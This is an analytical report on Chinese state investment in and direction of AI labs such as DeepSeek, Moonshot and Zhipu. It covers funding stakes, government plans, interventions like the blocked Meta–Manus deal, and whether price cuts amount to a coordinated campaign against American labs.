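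A short calculation shows how small the state's part was. A luggage maker called Anhui Korrun had put money into a fund that invested in DeepSeek, and it had to tell the stock exchange the price. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) reported that this fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265%. Dividing the price by the stake values the whole company at about 351 billion yuan. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts the national AI fund's investment at about 0.98 billion yuan, so:

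0.98 billion ÷ 351 billion = 0.0028, or 0.28%

This agrees with the register, but the match is slightly weaker confirmation than it appears, because a journalist could have calculated the 0.98 billion from the other two numbers. Either way, the state fund supplied only about 2% of the 51 billion yuan round. Liang put in about 20 billion, and Tencent about 10 billion.

WireScreen's figure for DeepSeek is now out of date, however, because a second funding round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at 615.5 billion. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relayed figures from the American news site The Information. That comes to about 28.5 billion yuan, or 4.6% of the company. Together with its diluted first stake, this brought the state's economic interest to just under 5%, about seventeen times the August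 level.

China Mobile is one of the new investors in DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that China Mobile holds about 7.7% of the second-round partnership, which holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile's indirect stake in DeepSeek is therefore about 1.3%.

The investors behind the 27% had different reasons to invest. Citic Securities put in as much as China Mobile, and 郑 confirms reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic to prepare its stock-market listing. That gave Citic a commercial reason to buy shares, even without instruction from the Party. Private investment was still much larger than state investment. Over both rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the total and state investors about 19%.

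The national AI fund also seems to have bought again. 智东西 reports a second investment of 1 billion yuan, which would buy 0.16% of the company at the new valuation. The registered capital partly supports this. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) lists it as rising from 16.447 million to 19.919 million yuan, so new shares make up 17.43% of the company. The partnership holds only 17.265%, and the remaining 0.16% matches the fund's reported second purchase, assuming it again bought directly. If so, the fund now owns about 0.39%.

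### Whether the state picks winners

State money mostly reached the leading start-ups late, which makes a long-range plan against the Western labs harder to believe than if officials had chosen these companies early and built them up. Liang's hedge fund paid for DeepSeek from 2023, and the national AI fund bought its first shares about seventeen months after R1 had made the company famous. Cheng (2026) reported a similar order at Moonshot in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, published in the state-owned China Daily. By May 2026, Beijing's AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and China Mobile had joined Alibaba and Tencent as shareholders. The food-delivery company Meituan led the latest round through its venture arm.

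But these are the companies that succeeded. If the state had backed hundreds of unknown start-ups and most had failed, a study of the survivors would miss nearly all of its early investments.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, uses investment data from across the wider AI field to compare the firms chosen by Chinese government venture funds with those chosen by private ones. Government funds spread their money over more of the country. They also backed firms that looked weaker at the time of investment but went on to grow faster than the firms private funds had chosen. Private investors tended to follow the government funds, especially when a firm looked weak and its home-town government had invested in it directly.

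So the usual order in the wider industry was the reverse of the one at DeepSeek. The faster growth is harder to interpret. One explanation the economists consider is that local officials may know things about a company that a distant investor doesn't. The public money may also have caused the growth, and a weak firm has more room to grow in percentage terms. None of this suggests that the officials were targeting foreign rivals. A city that finds a promising local firm and attracts private money to it is carrying out industrial strategy, and would have the same reasons to do so if OpenAI did not exist.

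### What a stake allows the state to do

An economic interest is a right to share in a company's profits and in the proceeds if it is sold. Investors can have a large economic interest but little say in what the company does, or the reverse. Yan Junjie's holding vehicles had 22.7% of MiniMax's shares after the company sold new stock in July 2026, but special shares had given him 72.1% of the votes when it listed in January.

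DeepSeek separated money from control even more sharply. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that investors in the June round had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, received no votes and could not sell for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. The second round used the same arrangement, so China Mobile has a larger economic interest than the national AI fund but no vote.

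Liang gave the fund a vote but refused one to Tencent, which had invested ten times as much. The most likely explanation is that a founder in China is more careful with a national fund than with any company, however rich.

The fund's vote has little force. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), Liang still owned 67.4% after the second round. China's Company Law requires a two-thirds majority to change a company's charter or merge it with another, and he has that even without the votes of the partnerships he manages, so he can outvote the fund on every question. The fund does gain information, because the same law lets a direct shareholder in a private company inspect its accounts. That access would help to show that officials were aware of what DeepSeek was doing.

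世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state-backed institutions stayed out of DeepSeek's second funding round because they would not accept its structure. Those that joined had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information about the company. A lab under tight state control could hardly offer state investors such terms. Officials may have let Liang set the share terms because they had other means of influencing him, but that would need separate evidence.

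Directors can influence a company in ways that shareholders cannot, since they help choose its managers and approve its plans between shareholders' meetings. Reports sometimes confuse voting rights with a board seat. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, from the newsletter ciw.news, says in its summary that Beijing got "the only outside seat", but the evidence in its text is about voting rights. It also reports an investor's statement that none of the private backers received a board seat, but that doesn't show whether the national AI fund did.

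Golden shares, also called special management shares, are a better tool for control because they can carry a board seat as well as a veto. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director can't outvote the other two, but he sees the company's plans and can tell officials early enough for them to object. This 1% matters more for control than the 18.1% of Moonshot that is split among eighteen bodies.

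A company can have a Party committee even if the state owns no shares in it. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three full Party members. In a state enterprise, the committee discusses and decides major questions. In a private company its formal role is weaker, and it is supposed to carry out the Party's policies, guide the company and check that it obeys the law. Such committees are so common that finding one in a lab proves little. An accuser would need to know what the committee did, for instance whether it had changed a release date or told engineers which model to copy. Few of the industry's leaders seem to be Party members. WireScreen reports that only seven of 52 prominent people in Chinese AI were marked as members on a February 2025 list, and that one of the seven ran a company.

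Officials can also influence a lab through things it needs more than money. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that state-backed investors offer computing power, data and industrial connections as well as capital. China Mobile, for example, owns large data centres and could offer Moonshot's Kimi to hundreds of millions of phone customers. A lab might do a lot to keep such a partner, even if that partner owned only 1% and had no vote.

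In a related argument, Angela Zhang says that a stake in DeepSeek lets the state keep the company's products in line with China's wider aims, above all by making its models work well on Chinese chips, which would increase demand for those chips. DeepSeek has moved in that direction, since its V4 models run on Huawei hardware. But it released V4 in April 2026, before the national AI fund invested in June, so the shares cannot have given officials the power to order the change. Officials could have asked for it without owning any shares.

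## What has Beijing planned for AI labs, and what has it ordered them to do?

China's published AI plans set national goals but contain no instructions for particular labs, so they are at most encouragement. In 2026, however, officials reportedly told private AI companies whose money they could accept and where their staff could travel, which is state direction if the reports are right.

### What the plans ask for

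The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, issued in July 2017, aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The United States Studies Centre describes more recent policies as a continuation of the same road map. RAND puts the 2030 goal at a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries, such as health care and farming. China could reach both figures without taking customers from OpenAI. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition, but it also encouraged foreign AI companies to open research centres in China, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to ruin them.

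In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued the "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. It addressed the document to provincial governments, ministries and agencies, so officials are the ones who must act. The main targets are for AI use. Smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) should reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

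One passage in "AI+" is relevant to Galloway's theory that the Party is flooding the market with cheap models. The State Council wants China to develop "internationally influential open-source projects" and proposes rewards for contributors, including course credit for students. It also calls AI an international public good and promises to help poorer countries build their own AI. The government therefore encourages Chinese labs to publish their weights, but the State Council didn't tell any company to publish a model or give any instructions about prices.

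The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). In the plan, which EUCLERA translated into English as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government calls for better AI chips, a national computing network and studies of very large computing clusters, and promises to explore paths towards general AI. Its most forceful language is about chips and basic software, where it intends to use "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs.

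None of the plan's AI chapters names a foreign lab or sets a target for market share abroad. The government's talk of winning the initiative in "fierce international competition" is weak evidence of hostile intent. Chorzempa notes that the American AI Action Plan aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He also points out that China's plan allows labs such as Alibaba to move towards closed models. If Beijing were relying on free models to damage American companies, it would have good reason to prevent this.

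These documents contain no plan to damage American labs, but Beijing would hardly publish one, so such a plan could still exist. The 2017 plan, which some people cite as proof of a campaign against those labs, is an industrial strategy.

### How a plan becomes action

The Five-Year Plan sets both binding and indicative targets. The binding ones mainly cover public services, the environment and security, and the government assigns responsibility for them to particular offices. Targets for industrial development are only indicative, and the government is supposed to create favourable conditions and let companies respond.

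Ministries turn the general goals into numerical targets. Four months after the State Council issued "AI+", the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies drew up a version for manufacturing, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (MIIT, 2026). Its targets for 2027 are serious use of three to five general-purpose models by manufacturers, 1,000 industrial agents and 100 good industrial datasets. The National Development and Reform Commission (2025) and the National Energy Administration wrote a similar document for the energy industry.

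The manufacturing document also comes closest to setting a target for power abroad. The ministries want two or three "globally influential ecosystem-dominating enterprises", meaning companies whose products many other firms build on. A company could hardly reach that position without winning business from foreign rivals. But the ministries don't say which companies should fill this role or whom they should displace, and governments have long wanted national champions.

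Local governments do most of the spending. The eight bodies encourage them to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what a company pays to develop and use AI. According to Cheng and Lim, Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and many provinces have written their own AI policies since 2017, relying more on subsidies, tax breaks and grants than on restrictions. The plan also guides banks. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, reports that some large Chinese banks aimed to increase their lending to innovative companies by about 30%.

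Every region and department must report its progress on the plan to the Party's Central Committee, and the plan promises a more precise system for assessing officials' performance. Officials who want promotion therefore need results their superiors can count, and data centres are easy to count. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments raced to build them to meet regional and national targets, often without checking whether the power grid could support them or whether anyone needed the computing power. The new plan is meant to return decisions about where to build them to the central government. RAND likewise found that the state had allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently.

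This system can move thousands of officials in the same general direction without an instruction to any lab, but it is much worse at producing specific results. Galloway's scheme would need particular companies to sell particular models at prices that hurt particular American rivals. That would take direct instructions, because nobody could arrange it by setting a target for the number of agents in factories.

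### The direct interventions

Officials have given direct instructions on other matters. The table lists the main cases and places each on the scale of state responsibility.

| Intervention | Date | Body responsible | Public evidence | Step on the scale | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance for American investment in labs | Reported April 2026 | NDRC and other agencies | Anonymous sources | Orders, if the reports are right | Keep technology and ownership in China |
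| Cancellation of Meta's purchase of Manus | 27 April 2026 | NDRC's foreign-investment review office | Published order | Carries out | Keep technology and staff from an American rival |
| Pressure to replace Nvidia chips | Reported from August 2025 | Cyberspace Administration and others | Anonymous sources and a scholar's summary | Encourages some firms, orders others | Build a Chinese chip industry |
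| Travel approval for AI staff | Reported May 2026, extended to families by September | Agencies not named | Anonymous sources | Orders, if the reports are right | Keep knowledge in China |
| Rules for public chatbots | In force since 15 August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies | Published regulation | Orders | Control content in China |

#### American investment

Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies to reject American money unless officials approved it. It attributed the claim about Moonshot to one person. Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* relayed that StepFun had received the same guidance, but said Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The many articles about this instruction therefore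 rely largely on one set of anonymous sources.

The ByteDance case shows how easily a report can overstate state direction. Early versions of the Reuters story said that regulators had "told" the company not to let shareholders sell their existing shares to Americans without clearance. Reuters later corrected this to say that regulators had "decided on" the restriction. According to the corrected story, several companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, had received an order, but ByteDance was not known to have received one.

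The NDRC phrased this as guidance, but a company planning to list its shares, as Moonshot was, would be unwise to ignore the state planner. If the report is accurate, this is clear state direction of at least two leading labs. But it is hard to see as an attack on a Western lab. Although American investors lose an opportunity, the Chinese labs lose a source of money they could have used to compete with OpenAI.

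#### Manus

The evidence is much better for Manus, an AI agent made by the start-up Butterfly Effect, which began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post story reprinted by ChinaTechNews, the company became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion.

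Chinese officials began looking into Meta's purchase of Manus almost at once. In March 2026 they barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the NDRC's Office of the Working Mechanism for Foreign Investment Security Review prohibited the purchase. Its one-line notice, quoted in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026), told the parties to withdraw from the deal, which they had already completed.

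Meta complied. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Beijing had given Meta several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its systems. From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the takeover.

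Here the state acted in its own name, and an American AI developer lost a product it had paid for. O'Melveny (2026), an American law firm, says that the NDRC acted on national security grounds, and the demand that Meta hand back technology fits that explanation. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that observers also saw the order as a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump. If so, Meta's loss was useful to Beijing because Washington might offer something to reverse it.

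The protective reading seems stronger. The Decoder also reports that before the ban there were talks about a compromise in which the founders would leave. Such talks fit a concern over who would end up with the founders' skills much better than a wish to hurt Meta. In any case, the order cannot be sabotage, because the NDRC announced it publicly. It may also have hurt China, since investors warned that the case could scare foreign backers away from Chinese technology companies.

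#### Chips

Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on Nvidia. It has used tax breaks and procurement mandates, and has informally told state-linked cloud providers and data centres to move away from Nvidia, according to *China's Approach to AI*, an essay by the media scholar Haiqing Yu (2026). The mandates make some buyers choose Chinese chips, which guarantees Huawei and smaller chip makers some customers while their products improve.

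News reports suggest that officials have encouraged some companies and given orders to others. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for the training. If that account is right, officials did not control the company's decision. A month later the same newspaper reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China. In November 2025 Reuters reported that state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese chips, and that those in the early stages of building would have to remove any foreign ones. All three stories rely on anonymous sources.

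The push has helped Chinese chip makers, which now have 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. In June 2025 RAND found that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware, which was slower than Nvidia's and in shorter supply. A lab that gives up Nvidia chips is likely to build its next model more slowly, but it gains protection against future American sanctions. Officials who push a lab towards that choice are putting self-reliance ahead of catching up with OpenAI as fast as possible.

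Nvidia loses sales, but the United States had already banned the export of its best chips to China. Beijing has retaliated against those controls through rare earths, a group of minerals used in electronics. Yu writes that China has "weaponised" its dominance in them to gain bargaining power. That is closer to economic warfare than anything officials have told the labs to do, but the state acted openly, and the move didn't involve the price or release of any AI model.

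#### Travel

The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, reported that some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but their use in private firms was new. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. In 2025, officials had only advised leading AI researchers to avoid the United States.

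By September the limits also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). These relatives now need permission even for short trips. Both stories rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who did not identify the agencies responsible. The industry ministry did not respond to questions about either.

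Published rules partly support the reports. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes border regulations that took effect on 15 September. Officials can now stop a citizen from leaving for breaking technology export rules and endangering China's industrial or technological security. The Cyberspace Administration said the measures were aimed at illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. The regulations don't require law-abiding engineers to ask permission before going on holiday, so they confirm the government's concern about leaks but not the approval system that Bloomberg described.

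These orders apply to individuals inside private companies. They also make it harder for Chinese labs to recruit, because an ambitious engineer may prefer to start a career abroad. If the government is willing to accept that, it must be worried about losing knowledge to American companies.

#### Content and licensing

In July 2023, seven bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued interim rules that directly control generative AI products. Any company with a public chatbot in China must keep it from producing content that the Party forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

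The same rules exempt services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they give officials little direct say over the version of a model that an American customer uses. They still give officials a great deal of general influence, because a lab that has upset the Cyberspace Administration could have trouble getting its next product approved.

### The power to compel

Many American accusations rest on what the Party-state could make a lab do, and the usual example is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for this help. Under Article 28, a person who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the act is a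 crime.

A Chinese lab could therefore receive a request for its foreign users' conversations and have no right to tell those users. The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when those agencies need data for a security or criminal investigation.

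Defenders of Chinese companies point to the words "in accordance with the law" in Article 7, and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the rights of citizens and organisations. These are real limits on paper, but a company relying on them would have to persuade a court to rule against the security services. Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership, so it would be rash to count on such a ruling.

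Article 7 covers help with intelligence work, which is a narrower scope than some critics suggest. It doesn't give the NDRC the power to set a chatbot's price or release date. Officials who wanted to influence such decisions would probably use informal pressure. Labs need them for licences, subsidised computing and perhaps permission to raise money, so officials may get their way without citing any law.

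None of this shows that an agency has used its powers on a particular lab. Article 7 applies equally to every organization in China, so it cannot help anyone tell a lab that works for the intelligence services from one that doesn't. It is a good reason for a foreign company to be careful about sending secrets to a Chinese chatbot, because the company has to consider what could happen. But accusing a lab of working for the intelligence services requires evidence of actual involvement, such as a request, a payment or the testimony of someone who took part.

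How much we can infer from the lack of such evidence depends on what the state is supposed to have ordered. A handful of people could carry out an intelligence request, and the law would forbid them to mention it, so we can infer little from public silence. A campaign to undercut American prices would be much harder to hide, because it would involve managers and investors at several companies over many months. Reporters learned of the instructions about American investment, Nvidia chips and travel from people familiar with them, which suggests that orders to private firms tend to leak. The lack of any similar report about prices is modest evidence against such a coordinated campaign.

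### How scholars describe the system

Most researchers who study China's AI policy reject the idea that China runs AI as a command economy, though they disagree about how much freedom companies have. RAND researchers credit private firms with most of the growth. They also say that American officials sometimes speak of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, while Chinese leaders want AI mainly for economic growth and military strength. The RAND researchers expect this policy to keep China at least a close second to the United States, despite the waste.

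Cheng and Lim analyse the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer of AI products, and argue that it collaborates with private companies more than outsiders assume. In their account, the central government sets the goals, local governments pay companies to follow them, and the companies help to shape the rules. Cheng and Lim also found that contracts and regulations restrict how companies use government data, and that companies often rely on other sources, contrary to the common belief that unlimited government data gives Chinese companies an advantage.

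They drew on company charters, contracts and policy documents, and acknowledge that public records can't reveal every channel of influence. They published in September 2025. Since then officials have used commands rather than collaboration, cancelling a completed takeover and reportedly telling private engineers to ask before travelling. Angela Zhang's explanation fits both periods. She told DigiChina that Chinese regulators often let a new technology grow with few restrictions, then intervene quickly once they see a concrete risk. The Manus sale may have presented such a risk, since it showed that a Chinese team could move to Singapore and sell its work to an American company.

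Officials also seem to use incentives and orders for different things. They use money to influence what labs build and who uses it. Apart from the content rules, nearly all the known orders concern capital, chips, companies or people crossing China's border. No known order concerns what a lab charges American customers or which models it gives away.

Yu explains how a state can have so much power over an industry and still let companies compete. She starts from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans power stations together with data centres, sends computing work to western provinces where land and electricity are cheap, and trains engineers in large numbers. It then invites companies to compete for customers. Yu calls the result "managed pluralism" because there are many rival companies, but the state controls the conditions they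 compete under and sets the rules.

Managed pluralism is another reason labs may act alike without a shared plan, since they use the same cheap electricity and hear the same official praise for open models.

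## Do price wars and free model releases look like a joint campaign?

The record looks much more like rivalry than a joint campaign. Chinese labs made their most dramatic price cuts in 2024 to take Chinese customers from one another, and in 2026 several of them raised prices while the American labs were still in business.

If Chinese labs were working together against American labs, they would cut prices mainly abroad, avoid undercutting one another at home, and keep prices low until the American labs gave up. Labs competing for themselves would undercut their closest rivals, whoever they were, and raise prices whenever customers would pay more.

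### The first price war

DeepSeek, then little known outside China, released its V2 model on 6 May 2024 at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens. Nine days later, ByteDance launched its Doubao models at 0.8 yuan. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024) reported that this was 99.3% below the industry average. It was the launch price of a new product, although Lin and others call it a 99% price cut.

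On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Baidu responded within four hours by making two of its models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. iFlytek and Tencent also cut prices within days, China Daily (2024) reported.

The price fell from 1 yuan to 0.8, then 0.5, then zero, as each company cut just enough to beat the last. Partners in a campaign against OpenAI would have had no reason to undercut one another.

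ByteDance advertised Doubao as 99.8% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises*. But OpenAI did not offer its services in mainland China, so the comparison was mostly meant to impress Chinese buyers. Liu Weiguang of Alibaba Cloud told China Daily that his company wanted to speed up the use of AI in the domestic market. Le noted at the time, in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*, that Chinese start-ups were the first to come under pressure.

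The large companies also sold cloud services. Caixin Global (2024) explained the price cuts as an attempt to win cloud customers while growth was slowing and telecoms companies were moving into the business. A firm that builds its software on Qwen is likely to rent Alibaba's servers too, so Alibaba can profit from a model it sells for almost nothing.

Liang Wenfeng said in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business publication Waves (暗涌) that DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war and had set its prices by adding a small profit to its costs. He said he had not expected the big companies to match those prices, because their models cost far more to run, and he compared their losses to the subsidies Chinese internet firms once used to win users. Liang had an interest in making DeepSeek look efficient, but a member of a joint campaign would be unlikely to tell a reporter that the other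 members were losing money by matching its prices.

### Prices since then

DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April 2026 at up to 24 yuan per million tokens. It soon offered a temporary 75% discount, then made it permanent in late May, leaving a top price of 6 yuan, according to Geo News (2026). Chinese competitors again responded. Xiaomi cut prices by up to 99%, and Tencent Cloud halved its price for a MiniMax model, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*. Analysts quoted by Jiang (2026), in *AI for less*, called the price cuts a land grab.

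Many people in the West noticed these cuts, but fewer noticed the price rises before and after them. *The AI token takeover in China*, in The Business Times, reports most of those rises.

| When in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Zhipu | Raised prices for software developers by 83% on the previous quarter |
| March | Tencent Cloud | Raised prices for its core models by more than 430% |
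| May | DeepSeek | Made the 75% cut on V4-Pro permanent |
| May–June | Xiaomi | Cut prices by up to 99% |
| June | Tencent Cloud | Halved its price for MiniMax-M3 |
| June | ByteDance | Released Doubao 2.1 at twice the price of the previous version |
| August | DeepSeek | Halved the price of its smaller V4-Flash model |

An analyst at IDC told Caixin that cloud companies were raising prices because computing hardware was in short supply. Use of Zhipu's models grew more than fourfold even though it had raised prices, so keeping them low would have cost it a lot of money.

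The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, found that the average Chinese token price almost doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Typical new foreign models cost about 118 yuan on the same basis, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). Chinese labs can therefore raise prices substantially and still undercut OpenAI. But if the goal were to take as many customers from OpenAI as possible, they would have had good reason not to raise prices.

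DeepSeek also announced that it would charge double during busy hours in Beijing. Reports disagree about what happened next. The Russian technology site ixbt.com says the higher rate began in July, while Digital Trends' *DeepSeek just slashed AI prices again* says the company dropped the idea in August. Either way, considering a price that would discourage use at busy hours suggests that DeepSeek is short of computers and has little capacity to flood a market.

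Chinese models have nevertheless begun to hurt American labs. Wang reports that in February 2026 they processed more tokens than American models for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had since cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its top model. Wang thinks a crowded home market pushed the Chinese companies abroad, as it had pushed makers of electric cars. This fits the order of events, since Chinese start-ups came under this pressure about two years before the American labs did.

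### What the losses show

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 and attributed the loss to development costs, especially computing. MiniMax lost $512 million in nine months on revenue of $53.4 million, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. Its adjusted loss, which leaves out some accounting items, was $186 million.

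A lab can lose a lot of money without selling below cost, because it spends so much on research into its next model. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the service itself but before research, is a better guide to its prices. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 56.3% in 2024 to 41.0% in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026).

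That average includes models Zhipu installs on customers' own machines, where price competition is weaker. Zhipu's margin on access sold over the internet was only 24.6% in the first half of 2026, up about 25 points from a year earlier, according to The Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI*. Zhipu must therefore have been selling online access at roughly cost in early 2025. Zhipu attributes part of the improvement to lower operating costs, and says the cost of producing a token fell by 80% in six months.

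Mo and Baptista reported in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* that Zhipu still lost 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, but spent 2.1 billion on research. Without the research spending, it would have roughly broken even.

MiniMax is more relevant to the question of a joint campaign because it earned over 70% of its revenue outside China. It gives foreigners free apps and then tries to sell them subscriptions and extras, as many American app companies do. According to its listing document on HKEXnews, its paying users rose from about 120,000 in 2023 to almost 1.8 million in the first nine months of 2025.

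### Rivalry over staff, subsidies and chips

The labs also poach each other's researchers. Lin describes companies including ByteDance and Tencent offering millions to people at competing labs, and says poaching is easy because every leading Chinese lab is within a two-hour flight of the others. Tencent does this while owning shares in all five leading start-ups. If the labs were dividing up the work of a common project, they would be foolish to let their partners take their staff.

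Local governments also compete with one another. The state-run magazine Liaowang found cities using computing vouchers to attract AI companies from elsewhere. One southern city offers up to 10 million yuan a year for training models, while a provincial capital in the north-east offers at most 1 million. Some rich cities in the Yangtze delta pay half the cost. The head of a software firm in Jiangsu told the magazine that Shanghai's subsidies and contacts had led his firm to set up a joint company there.

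These vouchers make Chinese AI cheaper, and foreign customers may share in the saving. But a mayor who pays a lab to move from Jiangsu to Shanghai is trying to take jobs from Jiangsu. Liaowang describes the contest as wasteful, and the central government seems to agree. In August 2025, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI, according to Fortune (2025). He meant provinces duplicating each other's investments, not cheap tokens.

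Even Chinese chip makers have been raising costs for the labs. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei was quoting 20% to 50% more for one of its AI processors than two months earlier, because memory had become scarce (IBTimes UK's *AI Bubble 'Bursting' in China's Stock Market* (2026) repeats the figures). One might expect a government determined to keep Chinese AI cheap for foreigners to press Huawei first to hold down its prices.

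### The campaign against involution

Chinese commentators call this kind of competition involution, or neijuan, meaning that companies compete so hard that nobody makes a profit. Xi Jinping has called for an end to "disorderly" price competition, and the Politburo has launched a formal campaign against it. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) is the main regulator involved.

Since 1998, China's Pricing Law has banned selling below cost to drive out competitors, but the government considers the ban too vague. It published a draft revision in July 2025 but had not finished it by September 2026, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Meanwhile, China's market regulator, SAMR, has promised to investigate the costs of companies that engage in "malicious" price cutting, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026).

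Carmakers have had the most attention. In January 2026 three agencies called in their executives, demanded an end to excessive competition and threatened severe penalties. By mid-January nearly all of the ten largest carmakers were offering promotions anyway, according to The Business Times' *Beijing warns carmakers as price war escalates* (2026). In September, Ruberry's *Beijing warns automakers against overseas price wars* (2026) reported that regulators had also told carmakers not to start price wars abroad.

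Regulators have been much easier on AI companies. The closest they are known to have come to intervening was in February 2026, when the big platforms were competing to get people to use their chatbots over the Lunar New Year. Alibaba put up 3 billion yuan, Tencent 1 billion and Baidu 500 million, according to Caixin Global (2026). Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a man who had used a chatbot once to get free milk tea and never went back.

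On 13 February, SAMR summoned seven platforms and told them to follow the laws on prices and unfair competition, according to *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (Cheng, 2026). The law firm CMS, in its *China regulatory update*, says only that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI promotions. A Caixin Global timeline shows that SAMR had already raised concerns about food delivery with several of the seven twice in 2025. The AI giveaways were for Chinese consumers, and the meeting did not concern what labs charge software developers.

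Officials have good domestic reasons to leave AI prices alone, since low prices help meet the "AI+" targets. Experts quoted by Huanqiu, a state-run news site, welcomed the latest price cuts because small firms and traditional manufacturers could now afford AI. Legal scholars 陈兵 and 董思琰 of Nankai University see both low-grade competition and the beginnings of monopoly among large models, but they also advise regulators to move cautiously.

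The warning to carmakers makes Beijing's silence about AI exports a little more suspicious, because it shows that officials can object to low prices abroad when they want to. But foreign governments have responded to cheap cars with tariffs, which they haven't done for cheap chatbots. On the scale of state responsibility, Beijing tolerates cheap AI exports and encourages cheap AI in general by subsidising computing.

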